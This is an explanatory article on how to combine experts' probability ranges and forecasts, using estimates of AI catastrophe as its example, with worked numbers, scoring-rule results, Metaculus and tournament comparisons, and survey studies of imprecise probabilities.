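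Using the midpoint means assuming that the two ends deserve equal weight, or that the probabilities between them are spread symmetrically on the percentage scale. A tiny lower end hardly affects the midpoint, as with any arithmetic mean, so a range of 0.0001–50% would also give 25%.

A uniform spread over log-odds assumes that equal steps in the strength of evidence are equally likely. For a range of 0.1–50%, it puts a third of the weight between 0.1% and 1%, where a uniform spread over percentages puts less than 2%. A uniform spread over log-probability is similar, but makes each doubling of the probability equally likely. As the last column shows, the log-probability spread treats an event and its opposite inconsistently. With a range of 10–90%, it gives 36% for catastrophe and also 36% for no catastrophe.

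The geometric mean of the odds at the two ends of a range is the median of a uniform distribution over the log-odds between them. For 0.1–50%, the median is 3.1% and the mean is 10%. Someone whose uncertainty about the right probability follows that distribution should use the mean to calculate an expected loss, because the geometric mean would understate the loss about threefold. Using the geometric mean therefore needs a different justification, such as treating the two ends as reports from two experts and accepting the arguments for averaging their log-odds. The geometric mean also gives almost the same answer for 0.1–50% as for 1–10%, even though only the first range includes a 50% chance of catastrophe.

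An expert can avoid all these assumptions by naming a best guess along with the range. Lyon later proposed a model of this kind, a credal set with one privileged probability in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the privileged probability helps with combining people's estimates, but how to interpret it is still an open question.

### Merging several experts' ranges

An analyst may want to combine several ranges without reducing any of them to a single number. The three experts in the first section answered 1–10%, 5–20% and 10–90%. The analyst can merge their answers in three simple ways.

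| Method | Merged range |
|---|---|
| Hull: from the lowest end to the highest | 1–90% |
| Intersection: only the values in every range | exactly 10% |
| Average of the lower ends and of the upper ends | 5.3–40% |

The hull keeps all the disagreement. Levi argued that a set of probabilities represents a divided group better than any average does. A 1989 theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish supports this. It shows that if the members of a group differ in both their probabilities and their values, no compromise between them is guaranteed to respect every preference they all share. A set can do this, because the group's preferences are then only those that every member shares. But adding experts can never narrow the hull. If another 99 experts all answered 5–10%, it would still be 1–90%, and one expert who answered 0–100% would make it useless.

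Adding averages of experts' probabilities to the set can also contradict something the experts agree on. Suppose two experts think that two safeguards fail independently. One gives each safeguard a 1/3 chance of failing, and the other gives each a 2/3 chance, so they put the chance that both fail at 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 27.8%. Their average for each safeguard is 1/2, and two independent safeguards with that chance would both fail 25% of the time. The averaged probabilities therefore imply that the safeguards tend to fail together, which both experts deny. A set that contains only the two experts' own probabilities avoids this, but Levi required credal sets to include every weighted average of their members.

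Taking the intersection makes sense only if each range is certain to contain the right answer. The method gives its most precise result when the experts are closest to contradicting each other. In this example, the ranges have only one value in common, so the result is exactly 10%, which is more precise than any of the three answers. If the first expert had said 1–9%, the ranges would have no value in common, and the method would give no result.

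Averaging the ends of the ranges always gives a result, but it can hide disagreement completely. If one expert says exactly 1% and another says exactly 99%, the averaged "range" is the single number 50%. The result also depends on the choice of scale disputed in the previous section. If we average the ends as log-odds, the merged range for the three experts is 3.7–39% instead of 5.3–40%. On either scale, the upper end depends heavily on the one expert who said 90%.

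### A worst-case rule for intervals

Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, ask how an analyst should turn several experts' intervals into one figure without knowing how the experts' information overlaps. Their motivating example is a 2018 survey in which company finance chiefs gave a "worst case" and a "best case" for economic growth, with a 1-in-10 chance that growth would be lower than the worst case and a 1-in-10 chance that it would be higher than the best. Such an interval has 80% coverage, meaning the expert is 80% confident that the outcome will fall inside it.

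In the model, the outcome is a number from 0 to 1, all the experts' intervals have the same coverage, and each additional expert adds less information than the one before. The optimal rule for limiting worst-case regret, measured in squared error as in the previous section, averages the midpoints of the intervals and then moves the result toward 0.5. How far it moves depends only on the coverage and the number of experts.

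If the intervals are too wide, the best guarantee comes from ignoring them and always answering 0.5. With n experts, this happens once the coverage reaches 1/√n, which is 71% for two experts and 32% for ten. The rule therefore gives no weight to intervals with 80% coverage, like those in the survey, whatever the size of the panel. Very narrow intervals aren't ideal either. For ten experts, the best coverage is about 17%, and the rule then gives the average midpoint a weight of about 35%, so an average midpoint of 0.05 would become 0.34. The worst-case regret would still be 0.240, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

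Yes-or-no outcomes show why wide intervals can contain so little information. If a catastrophe counts as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, both ends of an expert's interval have to be 0 or 1. With 80% coverage, every expert who puts the probability at 10% or less gives an interval from 0 to 0, and every expert above 10% and up to 90% gives one from 0 to 1. An expert at 15% therefore gives the same interval as one at 85%, and an expert at 0.1% gives the same interval as one at 10%.

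These intervals describe an outcome, while an answer of 1–10% to a question about AI catastrophe is a range of probabilities. To apply the theorem to such answers, an analyst has to treat the probability itself as the unknown quantity. The analyst must assume that it has a correct value, perhaps the one a fully informed observer would give, and that each expert has a probability distribution over that value. The ends of every expert's range must also mark the same percentiles of their own distribution. A person with a credal set has no such distribution, and few experts who give a range for P(doom) say how confident they are that it contains the correct value.

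Song and colleagues haven't tested the rule on real data, and they note that other rules may do better in particular situations. Moving a panel's estimate from 5% to 34% protects against a worst case in which the experts' reports omit most of what they know, but it would be a poor default for estimating a rare event. The result still gives survey designers a reason to specify the coverage they want instead of just asking for a range.

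### Updating a range

People who keep a range must also update it, and the results can be odd. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, learning something makes an exact credence vague. Suppose your range for AI catastrophe is 10–90%. A friend who knows the future takes a fair coin and writes the true answer, "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe", on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. The friend covers the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, which lands with "catastrophe" facing up.

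Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the catastrophe is coming, so your credence in heads must match your credence in catastrophe, 10–90%. If "no catastrophe" had landed face up, your credence in heads would also have become 10–90%. Philosophers call this widening "dilation". You could have predicted it before the toss, and White argues that a person who knows what they will believe tomorrow should already believe it today.

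Defenders reply that each probability in the credal set obeys this principle, and that the two outcomes of the toss leave you with different sets. In one set, heads and catastrophe are either both true or both false, while in the other exactly one of them is true. Both sets give the same range for heads. This answers much of White's objection, but it means that a range's endpoints leave out part of what the person believes. Somebody who has only the published figures "10–90%" and "50%" can't tell how the two events are connected. Dilation also weakens a result that the statistician I. J. Good proved for exact probabilities, roughly that free information has a positive expected value.

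The widest possible range, 0–100%, has a different problem, which is that updating by Bayes' rule never narrows it. The warning sign from earlier sections, which multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, moves 1% up to 9.2%, but it also moves 0.1% up to 1%. Each value that rises is replaced by a lower one that also rises, so the range is still 0–100% after any amount of evidence. The same problem remains if the range excludes exactly 0% and exactly 100%.

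Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and observed that someone who starts with a range slightly narrower than 0–100% can learn from evidence. But the result then depends heavily on where the range starts and ends. Suppose some evidence is 1,000 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. For a person who started at 0.1–99.9%, the bottom of the range rises to 50%. If they had started at 0.01–99.99%, it would rise to only 9%. Someone who knows almost nothing has little basis for choosing between 0.1% and 0.01%. Another proposal is to drop from the set any probability function that made the observed evidence extremely unlikely, but its supporters have not yet worked out exactly how to do this.

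### Scoring a range

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no single-number score for ranges can be strictly proper, meaning that none always rewards an honest report more than any other. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalize the proof and add that, under modest conditions, any measure of accuracy must give a range the same score as some single probability within it. For example, a measure that scores each range by its midpoint gives "exactly 50%" and "0–100%" the same score whatever happens, so a forecaster gains nothing by revealing how wide their range is.

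Schoenfield shows that a range can't be more accurate than every single credence either. Suppose the range for the mystery coin has an accuracy of 0.6 if the coin lands heads. As a single credence in heads rises from 0 to 100%, its accuracy if the coin lands heads changes smoothly from 0 to 1, so some credence also has an accuracy of 0.6. If this credence and the range differed in accuracy for tails, one would be more accurate for tails and equally accurate for heads. Schoenfield argues that an acceptable measure of accuracy can't allow this, because someone's evidence might require the range and someone else's might require the credence. The two must therefore be equally accurate for tails too.

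So accuracy alone can't require anyone to have a range. Schoenfield concludes that people who think accuracy is the only goal of belief should stop claiming that ranges are required. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler answer that the case for ranges never rested on accuracy, because a range is supposed to show how good the evidence is. Either way, analysts can't use accuracy alone to compare a forecaster who gives ranges with one who gives single numbers until they decide which number each range stands for.

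Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, reach a similar impossibility result and propose a way around it. One report may look better than another from one end of a forecaster's range and worse from the other end, so the forecaster can't say which is best. A user of the forecast can settle this by announcing how they will weight the two ends, but a forecaster who knows the weights can do just as well by reporting the weighted average instead of the range. The paper therefore proposes that the user announce a lottery over weights and draw from it only after receiving the forecast.

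For example, suppose a forecaster's true range is 1–10%, and the draw puts 30% of the weight on the lower end and 70% on the upper end. The user then acts on a probability of 7.3% and pays the forecaster a share of the benefit. To be sure of producing the right figure for every possible draw, the forecaster must report both ends honestly. This works if the forecaster accepts the drawn weights as a way to judge their own belief, and if the user's best action changes with the probability. It also requires that people can observe the outcome and pay the forecaster afterwards, which rules out extinction.

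A looser test checks only calibration. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a series of ranges calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. A forecaster who answers 1–10% to 200 questions passes if 2 to 20 of the events happen. Someone who answers 0–100% every time always passes, so the test can detect ranges that are too narrow, too high or too low, but not ones that are too wide.

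### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that policymakers ask experts for the probability of catastrophe and also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published the paper in May 2026. The proposal draws on Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of reasoning about evidence that keeps ignorance separate from chance.

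Lohn's main example is a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. The Belief in a star is the share of sides you know have one (1/6), and the Plausibility is the share that could have one (4/6). If you assume the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3.

For AI risk, an expert divides a total of 1 among certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. The die gives the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn uses such triplets to show how two groups of forecasters, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%, might agree about part of the evidence. Triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] match those two probabilities and have the same Belief. The groups would then disagree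 only about the evidence against catastrophe and the amount of ignorance. The triplets are hypothetical, since nobody asked the groups for them, but they show what the extra questions could reveal.

Combining experts is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which puts catastrophe at 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. The table gives Belief and Plausibility under both rules for three ways of treating the experts' remaining 85% and 80%.

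| Treatment of the remainder | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | 32% and 100% | 32% and 100% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | 4.2% and 4.2% | 3% and 32% |
| As in the row above, but with each expert only 30% reliable | 7.8% and 58% | 7.6% and 59% |

The same two answers can produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32% and a Plausibility from 4.2% to 100%. By comparison, the arithmetic mean of 15% and 20% is 17.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 17.4%. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results across methods are an important shortcoming.

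Dempster's figure of 4.2% also assumes a starting probability without stating it. When neither expert reports any ignorance, the rule multiplies their odds, which is correct if their evidence is independent and both started from 50%. If both had started from 5%, the evidence would have raised both their estimates, and the correct combined probability would be 46%.

When experts have studied the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling instead, partly because it is externally Bayesian. The brief explains this as meaning that the order of combining experts does not matter. Under the standard definition from the previous section, it means that the analyst gets the same result by pooling before or after everyone updates on shared evidence. A rule with this property can still depend on the order of the experts. For example, suppose we combine reports of 1%, 10% and 50% two at a time by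 the geometric mean of odds. Starting with 1% and 10% and then adding 50% gives 15.5%, while starting with 10% and 50% and then adding 1% gives 5.5%. The brief's explanation matches the standard definition only if an additional expert's report counts as evidence that multiplies the others' odds.

Turning a triplet into one probability requires another assumption, about what the missing evidence would show. The brief's formula, C/(C + N), assumes that the missing evidence would divide between catastrophe and no catastrophe in the same proportions as the available evidence. For the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], this gives 25%. A footnote in the brief describes ignorance as effectively a uniform prior of 0.5, but splitting the 0.996 evenly between the two outcomes gives about 50%. The formula's answer depends entirely on the ratio of two tiny numbers, even though the expert claims to know almost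 nothing. The results are even stranger when there is no evidence against a catastrophe. An expert with the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85] is only 15% certain of catastrophe, yet the formula gives a probability of 100%.

A related weakness of plausibility is that it is close to 100% for any disaster people know almost nothing about, so a government can't use it to choose which of several poorly understood risks to deal with first. Lohn expects that the large figures for AI may motivate more aggressive policy, but when people know so little, those figures would mostly measure ignorance. The two extra questions are useful even without these calculations, because the answers can show whether an expert who says 25% has strong evidence on both sides or hardly any on either.

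## Tests on forecasts with known outcomes

Each way of averaging is right under some assumptions about what the experts know, so we can't choose between them by theory alone. We can also use each method to pool old forecasts whose outcomes we now know, then compare the scores. People have done this with trivia questions, geopolitical forecasts, and forecasts from public forecasting sites and language models. In the larger sets of human forecasts, the geometric mean of odds tends to score a little better than the arithmetic mean of probabilities, but much of its advantage has a cause that may not apply to AI catastrophe.

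As before, lower Brier and log scores (log loss) are better. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69.

### Trivia and geopolitics

*Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (Seaver 1978) compared averaging with group discussion. Ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, gave probabilities for 20 two-answer questions under each of five conditions, which ranged from no contact to discussion until everyone agreed. Equal-weight averages of the individual answers were generally as good as the probabilities groups gave after interacting. Interaction made the answers more extreme but less well calibrated. The arithmetic and geometric averages scored about the same, as expected, because individual answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the two are often close. For example, the arithmetic mean of 20% and 60% is 40%, and the geometric mean of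 odds gives 38%.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger test, using predictions of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 forecasters. The model treats each person's log-odds as a noisy copy of the correct log-odds, shrunk toward zero by the same factor for everyone. Averaging the log-odds removes much of the noise, and multiplying the average by a single number undoes the shrinkage. The result, an extremized geometric mean of odds, had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean, the median and more elaborate rules such as the beta-transformed linear pool. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median.

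The forum post *Aggregating forecasts* points out that the real forecasts did not follow the statistical distribution the model assumes, and that the researchers fitted the multiplier to the data at hand. The first problem isn't very serious, because a formula can work well even if its derivation is wrong. The second makes it harder to know how much of the advantage would remain on new questions.

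The median can also do well with human forecasters. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used the first 30 forecasts on each question in a forecasting tournament, leaving out questions where those forecasts took more than two weeks to arrive. The median generally beat the mean, which outliers affect more. The researchers also tested using only the 10 or 20 forecasts that ranked highest on various indicators of quality. Fewer of these selections improved on the median of all 30 forecasts than on the mean, perhaps because careless forecasts already have little effect on the median.

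### Hundreds of Metaculus questions

The most direct comparison of the usual summaries is a forum analysis of 847 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Half the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The analyst scored each summary twice, once weighting all forecasts equally and once giving recent forecasts more weight.

| Summary | Log loss, equal weights | Log loss, recent forecasts weighted more |
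|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.409 | 0.368 |

Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds improved the log loss slightly, from 0.438 to 0.409. This is equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 66.4% instead of 64.5% on every question. Weighting by recency helped more, improving the arithmetic mean's score by 0.046. The recency-weighted arithmetic mean also beat every summary with equal weights. For a survey of AI experts, this suggests that dropping outdated answers could matter more than the formula used to combine them.

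The geometric mean of probabilities did best, despite treating an event and its opposite inconsistently. Metaculus questions tend to ask whether something newsworthy will happen, and users had overestimated how often the answer would be yes. The geometric mean of probabilities is always at or below the geometric mean of odds, so it happened to correct some of this bias. When another analyst reversed the questions, so that every "yes" became a "no", it performed much worse. It also no longer did best when the analyst later reran the test on newer data.

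Another comparison covered 856 questions and then a more recent sample of 330. The Metaculus community had become better calibrated by the time of the second sample. All the scores use recency weights.

| Summary | Brier, 856 questions | Brier, recent 330 | Log loss, 856 questions | Log loss, recent 330 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.391 | 0.310 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.091 | 0.380 | 0.294 |
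| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.090 | 0.370 | 0.290 |

The geometric mean of odds was still ahead, but its lead over the median fell by more than half on both scores. Its lead over the arithmetic mean shrank from 0.006 to 0.004 on the Brier score, but only from 0.021 to 0.020 on the log score. With only 330 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### How far to extremize

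Extremizing multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1 to correct the underconfidence of averages. It can also correct for individual forecasters who hedge toward 50%. For two forecasters who start from 50%, have independent evidence and report its strength correctly, the right factor is 2. Tammet and colleagues calculate how this factor changes when the forecasters misreport that strength. It falls to 1 if both exaggerate their log-odds twofold, so the geometric mean of odds needs no correction, and rises to 4 if both report only half the log-odds their evidence supports.

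The best factor for Satopää and colleagues' data was between 1.16 and 3.92. When probabilities are small, factors across that range give very different results. The table shows the results of applying several factors to the panel of five from the first section, whose geometric mean of odds was 3.5%.

| Extremizing factor | Pooled probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 3.5% |
| 1.16 | 2.1% |
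| 1.5 | 0.67% |
| 1.73 | 0.31% |
| 2.5 | 0.024% |
| 3.92 | 0.0002% |

On Metaculus, a factor of 2.5 was too high. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, it worsened the log loss of the geometric mean of odds from 0.370 to 0.386, but barely changed the Brier score, which punishes confident mistakes less. An analyst then tried a factor of 1.5, which improved the scores.

Critics replied that this was hindsight. Some adjustment will always improve past forecasts unless they were already perfectly calibrated. By Metaculus's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident afterward, so a factor that suited the old questions could be too large for new ones. Metaculus users can also see the community's forecast before making their own, so their forecasts contain less independent evidence for extremizing to combine.

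A fairer test is to choose the factor from past questions and apply it to later ones. One of the critics did this by fitting the factor to the latest 100 questions each time. Over about 200 recent questions, extremizing did only marginally better than the median and the plain geometric mean of odds. Extremizing therefore seems to have helped while the community was underconfident, but to have lost most of its advantage once the community no longer was.

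The factor of 1.73, the square root of 3, comes instead from Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem about experts whose information has diminishing returns. Their formula gives 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and approaches 1.73 for large groups. Because the factor doesn't come from the forecasts being scored, it isn't open to the charge of hindsight. However, the theorem concerns numerical estimates under squared error, and applying it to log-odds is an analogy. Neyman himself advised choosing the factor from data.

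The formula also requires a starting estimate to push the average away from. In a test on 899 Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the geometric mean of odds had a log loss of 0.370. The formula improved this to 0.351 with a starting estimate of 50%, and to 0.340 with one of 36%. The 0.340 result benefits from hindsight, because 36% was the share of these questions that turned out to be "yes".

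The choice of starting point can reverse the direction of the adjustment, as in the earlier example of two experts at 25%, and experts on AI catastrophe have not agreed on a starting point. A factor of 1.73 lowers the panel's 3.5% to 0.31% if the starting point is 50%, but would raise it to 8.3% if the panelists had started from 1%.

### Is the geometric mean of odds just more extreme?

Defenders of averaging probabilities attribute these results to underconfidence in the crowds tested. The geometric mean of odds usually lies further from 50% than the arithmetic mean of probabilities, and almost any method that moved these forecasts away from 50% would have improved them. If that is the whole explanation, the geometric mean's advantage should disappear once each mean is combined with its best extremizing factor.

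The analysis of 899 Metaculus questions allows this comparison, with factors chosen in hindsight for both means.

| Log loss | Arithmetic mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no extremizing | 0.439 | 0.410 | 0.029 |
| Equal weights, best factor | 0.399 | 0.391 | 0.008 |
| Recency weights, no extremizing | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.022 |
| Recency weights, best factor | 0.355 | 0.350 | 0.005 |

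Extremizing both means removes about three quarters of the difference. On the Brier score, the remaining difference is 0.001. The objection is therefore mostly right for Metaculus. The geometric mean of odds may have a small advantage of its own, perhaps because it responds more to well-informed forecasters with extreme views. But a difference of 0.005 on one platform is too little evidence to establish that.

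The best factor was also slightly lower for the geometric mean of odds (1.55 with recency weights) than for the arithmetic mean (1.60), as we would expect if the geometric mean is already a little extremized. An analyst who chooses the geometric mean of odds because of its record is therefore partly assuming that the new panel is underconfident too. For a panel that puts catastrophe at a few percent, underconfidence would mean that the true risk is even lower, which a record on elections and product launches doesn't show.

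### Pooling forecasts from language models

An analyst can collect much larger samples from language models by asking the same model a question many times. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) pooled ten forecasts for each question from an AI forecasting system. The mean, the median and a trimmed mean that left out the highest and lowest forecasts performed about equally well, and all were much better than a single forecast chosen at random.

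*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also compared averaging in log-odds with averaging in probabilities across repeated runs of a system, and neither was consistently better. The paper does identify one practical advantage of log-odds, which is that a failed run distorts the average less. The system records a failed run as 50%, which is zero in log-odds. If four runs give 95% and one fails, averaging in probabilities gives 86%, while averaging in log-odds gives 91%. This would matter for a survey in which people answer "50%" to mean that they have no idea.

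Repeated runs of one system share most of their information, so they are more like one expert asked several times than a panel of experts. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) pooled different forecasters instead. They used 70 combinations of model, prompt and available information, divided into 16 overlapping comparisons of more than 1,000 subquestions each. In 11 of the 16, at least one pair of weaker forecasters did better than the strongest forecaster when combined in a linear pool with weights learned from earlier questions. Because each comparison had about 70 possible pairs on average, this is stronger evidence that good pairs exist than that they can be picked in advance. Adding more models did not consistently help. Learned weights mattered, but learning them requires a long record of outcomes.

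Studies disagree on whether extremizing improves language models' forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of forecasting bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Platt scaling adjusts log-odds with a curve fitted to outcomes, and it is the same as extremizing when it only multiplies them by a factor above 1. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), extremizing the average forecasts of language models by a fixed factor of 1.73 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. It also increased the mismatch between a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite by 61%. A factor that improves one set of forecasters' predictions can worsen another's, which is another reason to fit it to their past performance.

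### Probabilities below 1%

None of the Metaculus results show how the summaries perform at very low probabilities. The analysis used whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so it could not distinguish a forecast of 0.001% from one of 1%. This excludes the cases where the two means differ most. In the earlier example of nine people at 10% and one at one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds was 1.7%. If the lowest possible answer is 1%, that mean rises to 8.0%, close to the arithmetic mean of 9.1%. A good record under this limit doesn't show whether one extremely low answer should reduce the estimate to 1.7%.

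Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, using two imaginary forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G does the same but never reports less than 1%, even for events with a probability of one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They say each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

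The test needs so many forecasts because F and G differ on only 1% of events, and then by less than one percentage point. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is about 0.000025 on the log score and 0.0000003 on the Brier score, while luck moves the score on a single event by several tenths. The number of forecasts needed grows with the variance of the scores divided by the square of the advantage. If ε is the lowest probability G will give, this is on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. Setting ε to 1% gives the two figures in the essay, which leave out the constants. Including them gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion.

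But the calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events, so most of the noise comes from one of them having luckier questions. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is at least 1%, and the noise from those questions cancels out. F would then need only about 110,000 questions under the log score or 80,000 under the Brier score. About 99% of those questions don't affect the comparison, so a tester who used only events with true probabilities below 1% would need roughly 1,000.

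Large overestimates are even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, we have good reason to doubt the forecasts, because there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events if they were right. For forecasts of 0.01%, we would need about 30,000 events, with none happening, to have equally good reason for doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling a systematic overestimate of tail risks "simply empirically undetectable". It is hard to detect in an ordinary forecasting record, but researchers could detect it with a test designed for rare events.

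Such a test would still have to use events like bank failures or industrial accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, which better statistics can't answer, is that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to a very different one. They give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. We would not believe that prediction, and they think human extinction from AI is similarly far from anything forecasters have practiced on.

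Ordinary tournaments may even encourage forecasters to avoid low numbers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 38% of the winning bot makers in a 2025 Metaculus tournament set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts, and that the winners who did so tended to score higher. Going from 1% to 0.01% gains very little if the event doesn't happen, while one confident mistake can erase a season's gains. A capped bot is much like forecaster G. Its 1% may be a sensible tournament answer without being its maker's estimate of the risk.

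Uncertainty also raises the forecast with the best expected score. On the mixture reading, a forecaster who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right should report 0.505% under any proper scoring rule. That is about 50 times the lower figure and half the higher one.

### Forecasts about AI and other global risks

Questions about AI progress are closer to the subject of AI catastrophe, though still far from it. In a review of its own record on AI, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions. That is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but much worse than the scores of around 0.12 in the broader samples above. Forecasters' accuracy on the site as a whole is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on AI, although the gap may reflect differences in question difficulty rather than less skill.

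The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked the same people about near-term events and long-term risks. Its 169 participants were experts in particular fields and superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, far more than any difference between formulas on Metaculus. Still, the medians did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

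Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

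Pooling could not have corrected this. For the Olympiad result, the arithmetic mean of the two groups' probabilities is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 4.5%. Extremizing would have increased the error, since a factor of 1.73 turns the superforecasters' 2.3% into 0.15%. The four outcomes are not independent tests, because they all resulted from the same rapid progress in language models. But a panel's forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same weakness, because a wrong assumption about the pace of AI would affect many of them at once.

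The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. Giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters, as Metaculus does with recent forecasts, would therefore have had little effect on the tournament's risk estimates. The results also don't show that the groups' near-term errors carry over to their views on catastrophe. Someone who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the danger, but faster progress on mathematics tests doesn't by itself show how likely people are to lose control of AI.

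## Studies that ask people for ranges

Forecasting sites and tournaments usually ask for single numbers, but some survey researchers let people answer with a range. Their studies have found that two common assumptions are often wrong: that a single number is exactly what the person believes, and that the midpoint of a range is the person's best guess.

### How many people give a range

In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) asked older Americans without dementia for the percent chance that they would develop it. They added the questions to the 2016 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey of people over 50. After giving a number, people said whether it was exact or rounded. Those who had rounded could then give a more careful number or a range.

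Of 1,255 respondents, 35% said their first number was exact, 14% gave a different single number, and 47% gave a range or were too unsure to name any number. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth were at least 80 points wide. More educated people were more likely to have an imprecise probability, so difficulty with percentages doesn't fully explain the ranges.

Two other studies asked every respondent for the lowest and highest probability they considered possible. *Imprecise health beliefs and health behavior* (Delavande, Del Bono and Holford, 2025) surveyed recent UK graduates about COVID-19 in the summer of 2020. *Navigating Ambiguity* (Kerwin and Pandey, 2025) used a 2012 survey that asked sexually active adults in Malawi how likely a person is to catch HIV in a year of unprotected sex with an infected partner.

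| Study | People | Risk | Share with an imprecise answer | Width of ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giustinelli and colleagues | 1,255 | Developing dementia | 47% | Median of 20 points |
| Delavande and colleagues | 707 | Catching COVID-19 within three months | At least 90% | Mean of 23 points |
| Kerwin and Pandey | 1,284 | Catching HIV from a partner within a year | 23% | Mean of 21 points, leaving out people with no range |

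The graduates and the Malawians answered similar questions, so the wording probably doesn't explain why ranges were so much more common in the UK. Kerwin and Pandey suggest that familiarity does. People in Malawi had lived with HIV for decades, while COVID-19 was only a few months old. AI catastrophe is more like COVID-19 in this respect, so a survey that lets experts give only one number is likely to hide a lot of imprecision.

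Imprecision also depends on what the question leaves open. The dementia survey asked some people how likely they were to buy insurance for long-term care, and 42% had an imprecise probability. The share fell to 25% when the interviewer told them to suppose they would never get dementia, and to 17% when the interviewer told them to suppose they would get it. An expert's range for AI catastrophe may similarly combine doubt about whether human-level AI will arrive with doubt about what would happen if it did. Asking about the two separately could show which one makes the range wide.

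### Where single answers fall within a range

In the dementia survey, 442 people gave a number first and then a range. Only 11% gave the midpoint of their range, while 58% gave another number inside it and 31% gave a number outside it. Another 78 people volunteered a range and then had to choose one number. They were more consistent, since 91% chose a number inside their range, but only 17% chose the midpoint.

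The midpoint of a range may be close to many people's best guess without matching it, partly because people like round numbers. The midpoint of 10–20% is 15%, but someone who thinks in tens will give 10% or 20% as their best guess.

Quick answers also tended to overstate small probabilities. Eight people who said their first number was rounded then settled on exactly 0%, though their first numbers had averaged 16%. Eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but Giustinelli and colleagues found the same tendency among people who gave ranges. If experts on AI do this too, a survey that uses their first answers will overstate the probabilities held by those who think the risk is very small.

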